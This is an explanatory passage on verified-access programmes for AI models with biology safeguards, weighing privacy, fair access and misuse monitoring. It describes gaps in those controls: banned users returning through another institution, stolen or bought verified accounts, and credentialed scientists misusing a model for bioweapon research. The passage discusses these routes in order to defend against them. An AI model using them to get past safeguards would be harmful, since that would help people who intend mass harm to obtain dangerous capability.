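Verification and monitoring both reduce privacy. A researcher may not want an AI company to link an unpublished idea to their name, and a clinician's questions may contain details about patients. The provider also has to keep some record of requests to compare them over time.

A hospital or university could reduce the problem by vouching for its staff without naming them, so that the AI company knows a user is a verified clinician but not which one. The company could also delete unflagged conversations quickly and let employees read a conversation only after an automated check has flagged it. These limits weaken monitoring. For example, a company that never learns names may not notice when someone it has banned returns through another institution.

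Verification also favours people whose status is easy to prove. Staff at a large research hospital can show a licence and an institutional email address. A student, an independent researcher or a nurse in a country without a searchable register may not be able to, and a parent worried about an overdose has no credential to show.

Providers could accept other evidence, such as published work or a recommendation from a verified colleague, and let people appeal. They can help more people by refusing less in the version everyone uses, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology safeguards. Fewer people then need to apply. To judge whether a programme excludes too many, outsiders would need to know how many applicants it rejects, from which countries and institutions, and how long the others wait.

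An attacker could also steal or buy access to a verified account. Physical security keys make this harder, and limiting each account to its owner's field makes a stolen one less useful. For example, a cardiologist's account wouldn't give access to detailed virology, and sudden questions about growing viruses would stand out.

These defences don't stop a genuine scientist with bad intentions. Anthropic published a large collection of misuse cases in September 2026, and *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (Campbell, 2026) reported that some involved scientists. Such scientists might pass any credential check, so the provider still has to monitor verified accounts and refuse the most dangerous requests from everyone.
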